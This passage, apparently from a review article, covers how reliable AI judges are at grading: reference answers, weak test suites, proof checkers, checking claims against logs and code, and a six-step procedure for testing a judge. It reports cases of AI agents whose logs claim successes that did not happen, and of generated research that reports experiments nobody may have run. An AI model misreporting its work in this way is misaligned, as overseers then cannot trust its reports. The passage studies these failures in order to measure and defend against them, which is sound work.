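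The judge also has to use the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references for science questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by them. With the wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. But a judge that follows references closely will also reproduce their mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution gave some correct answers almost no marks. A judge can write its own reference, but *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps only when the judge's answer is right.

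Running tests on a program checks what it does, regardless of its comments and layout, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests cover too few cases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function that had to handle missing values in either of two inputs. The test covered only the case where both had missing values, and an incorrect repair passed. *UTBoost* (2025) ran stronger tests on 584 repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and found that 15.7% were wrong.

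Language models can write tests too, but their tests are less dependable. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best system's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the official repair in 59% of tasks. They also accepted other correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones in only 9% of tasks.

A formal proof checker requires a proof in a precise logical language and checks every step by fixed rules, so confident phrasing and neat headings have no effect on it. The main risk is mistranslating the question into that language. If someone accidentally formalizes a claim about all numbers "greater than 5 and less than 3", the checker will accept a proof of it, because no such numbers exist and the claim is therefore trivially true. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Most arguments outside mathematics and software can't be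 put into this form.

### Checking claims against a record

Reports of research and of agents' work can describe things that never happened. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer that sees only a paper cannot tell whether anyone ran the experiments in it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of flaw in AI-generated research projects, such as training on the test data. With only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44.3% to 30.0%.

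An ordinary program can do some of this checking. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used one to trace each number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log contained the same false result. An AI judge flagged 23 of those 25. A judge is therefore still useful alongside outside evidence, because it may flag an implausible result even when the records agree.

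An agent's own log can mislead a judge by reporting a success that didn't happen. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, asked judges whether an event had happened in a generated video clip. Three Qwen judges wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of the failed clips when they saw only the video, and 78% to 90% when they also saw a log reporting success. When they were given the log but told to use only the video, they still accepted 41% to 63%. The log barely affected GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted 12% without it and 14% with it. Xu recommends showing the judge only the evidence that can settle each question, such as the video for what happened in it and the log for which tools the agent used.

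A genuine but incomplete record can also mislead judges. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges look for citations of technical standards that newer ones had replaced. In 24 cases, they deleted the replacement from the official record, so the old standard appeared to be in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these errors from the documents alone, but only 1 when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning these three judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also led to some false alarms.

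### Tasks without a complete check

Outside evidence can settle some claims in research syntheses, advice and essays. For example, a program can confirm that a cited study exists and that a number matches its source. But there is no answer key for whether a synthesis gave a weak study too much weight. Whether advice is good depends on the person's circumstances, and sometimes on what happens later. An essay can be badly argued even if all its facts are correct.

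Judges also agree less when they have no reference answer to check against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of three models decided whether reviews of scientific papers had found errors from a known list, and their agreement was 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide, without a list, whether other criticisms of the papers were valid. Even higher agreement wouldn't prove the judges right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

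### Testing a judge before use

A developer can measure most of these weaknesses before relying on a judge.

1. **Collect answers from the intended task and establish which are right without using the judge.** Check the supposedly sound answers carefully. In Dong's study, the judge flagged some real defects in material that was meant to be free of them.

2. **Make matched versions that vary form and correctness separately.** Each question needs a plain right answer, a polished right answer, a plain wrong answer and a polished wrong answer. The polish must add nothing that bears on correctness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, test padding separately from polish, show each pair in both orders, and give credit for robustness only when both verdicts are right. They also use several kinds of planted error, for good reason. On a set of difficult items, Claude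 Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but scored only 59.2% when the error was a missing qualification.

3. **Include right answers that resemble the wrong ones, and check the judge's reasons.** Shah and colleagues pair each outdated citation with the same citation on an earlier date, when it was still valid. A judge that objects to every old document fails this control. They count an error as caught only if the judge names it.

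4. **Use the exact prompt planned for real use, and run it more than once.** When Dong reworded the task to focus on one step of a program instead of the whole problem, the share of correct code that the judge flagged fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of faulty code fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. Repeating an unchanged prompt shows how many verdicts vary by chance.

5. **Report false positives and false negatives separately from overall agreement.** In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. That single figure combines a false-positive rate of about 3% with a false-negative rate of 15%. The matched versions also give two differences worth reporting:

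   effect of form = share of polished wrong answers accepted − share of plain wrong answers accepted

   effect of correctness = share of polished right answers accepted − share of polished wrong answers accepted

If a judge accepts 20% of plain wrong answers, 50% of polished wrong ones and 90% of polished right ones, polish raises the acceptance of wrong answers by 30 points, and correctness raises the acceptance of polished answers by 40.

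6. **Test the judge again after any model has trained on its scores.** Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges' results on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how well they worked as training rewards. The new test needs fresh answers from the trained model, and people or an outside check, not another AI judge, should decide which of them are right.
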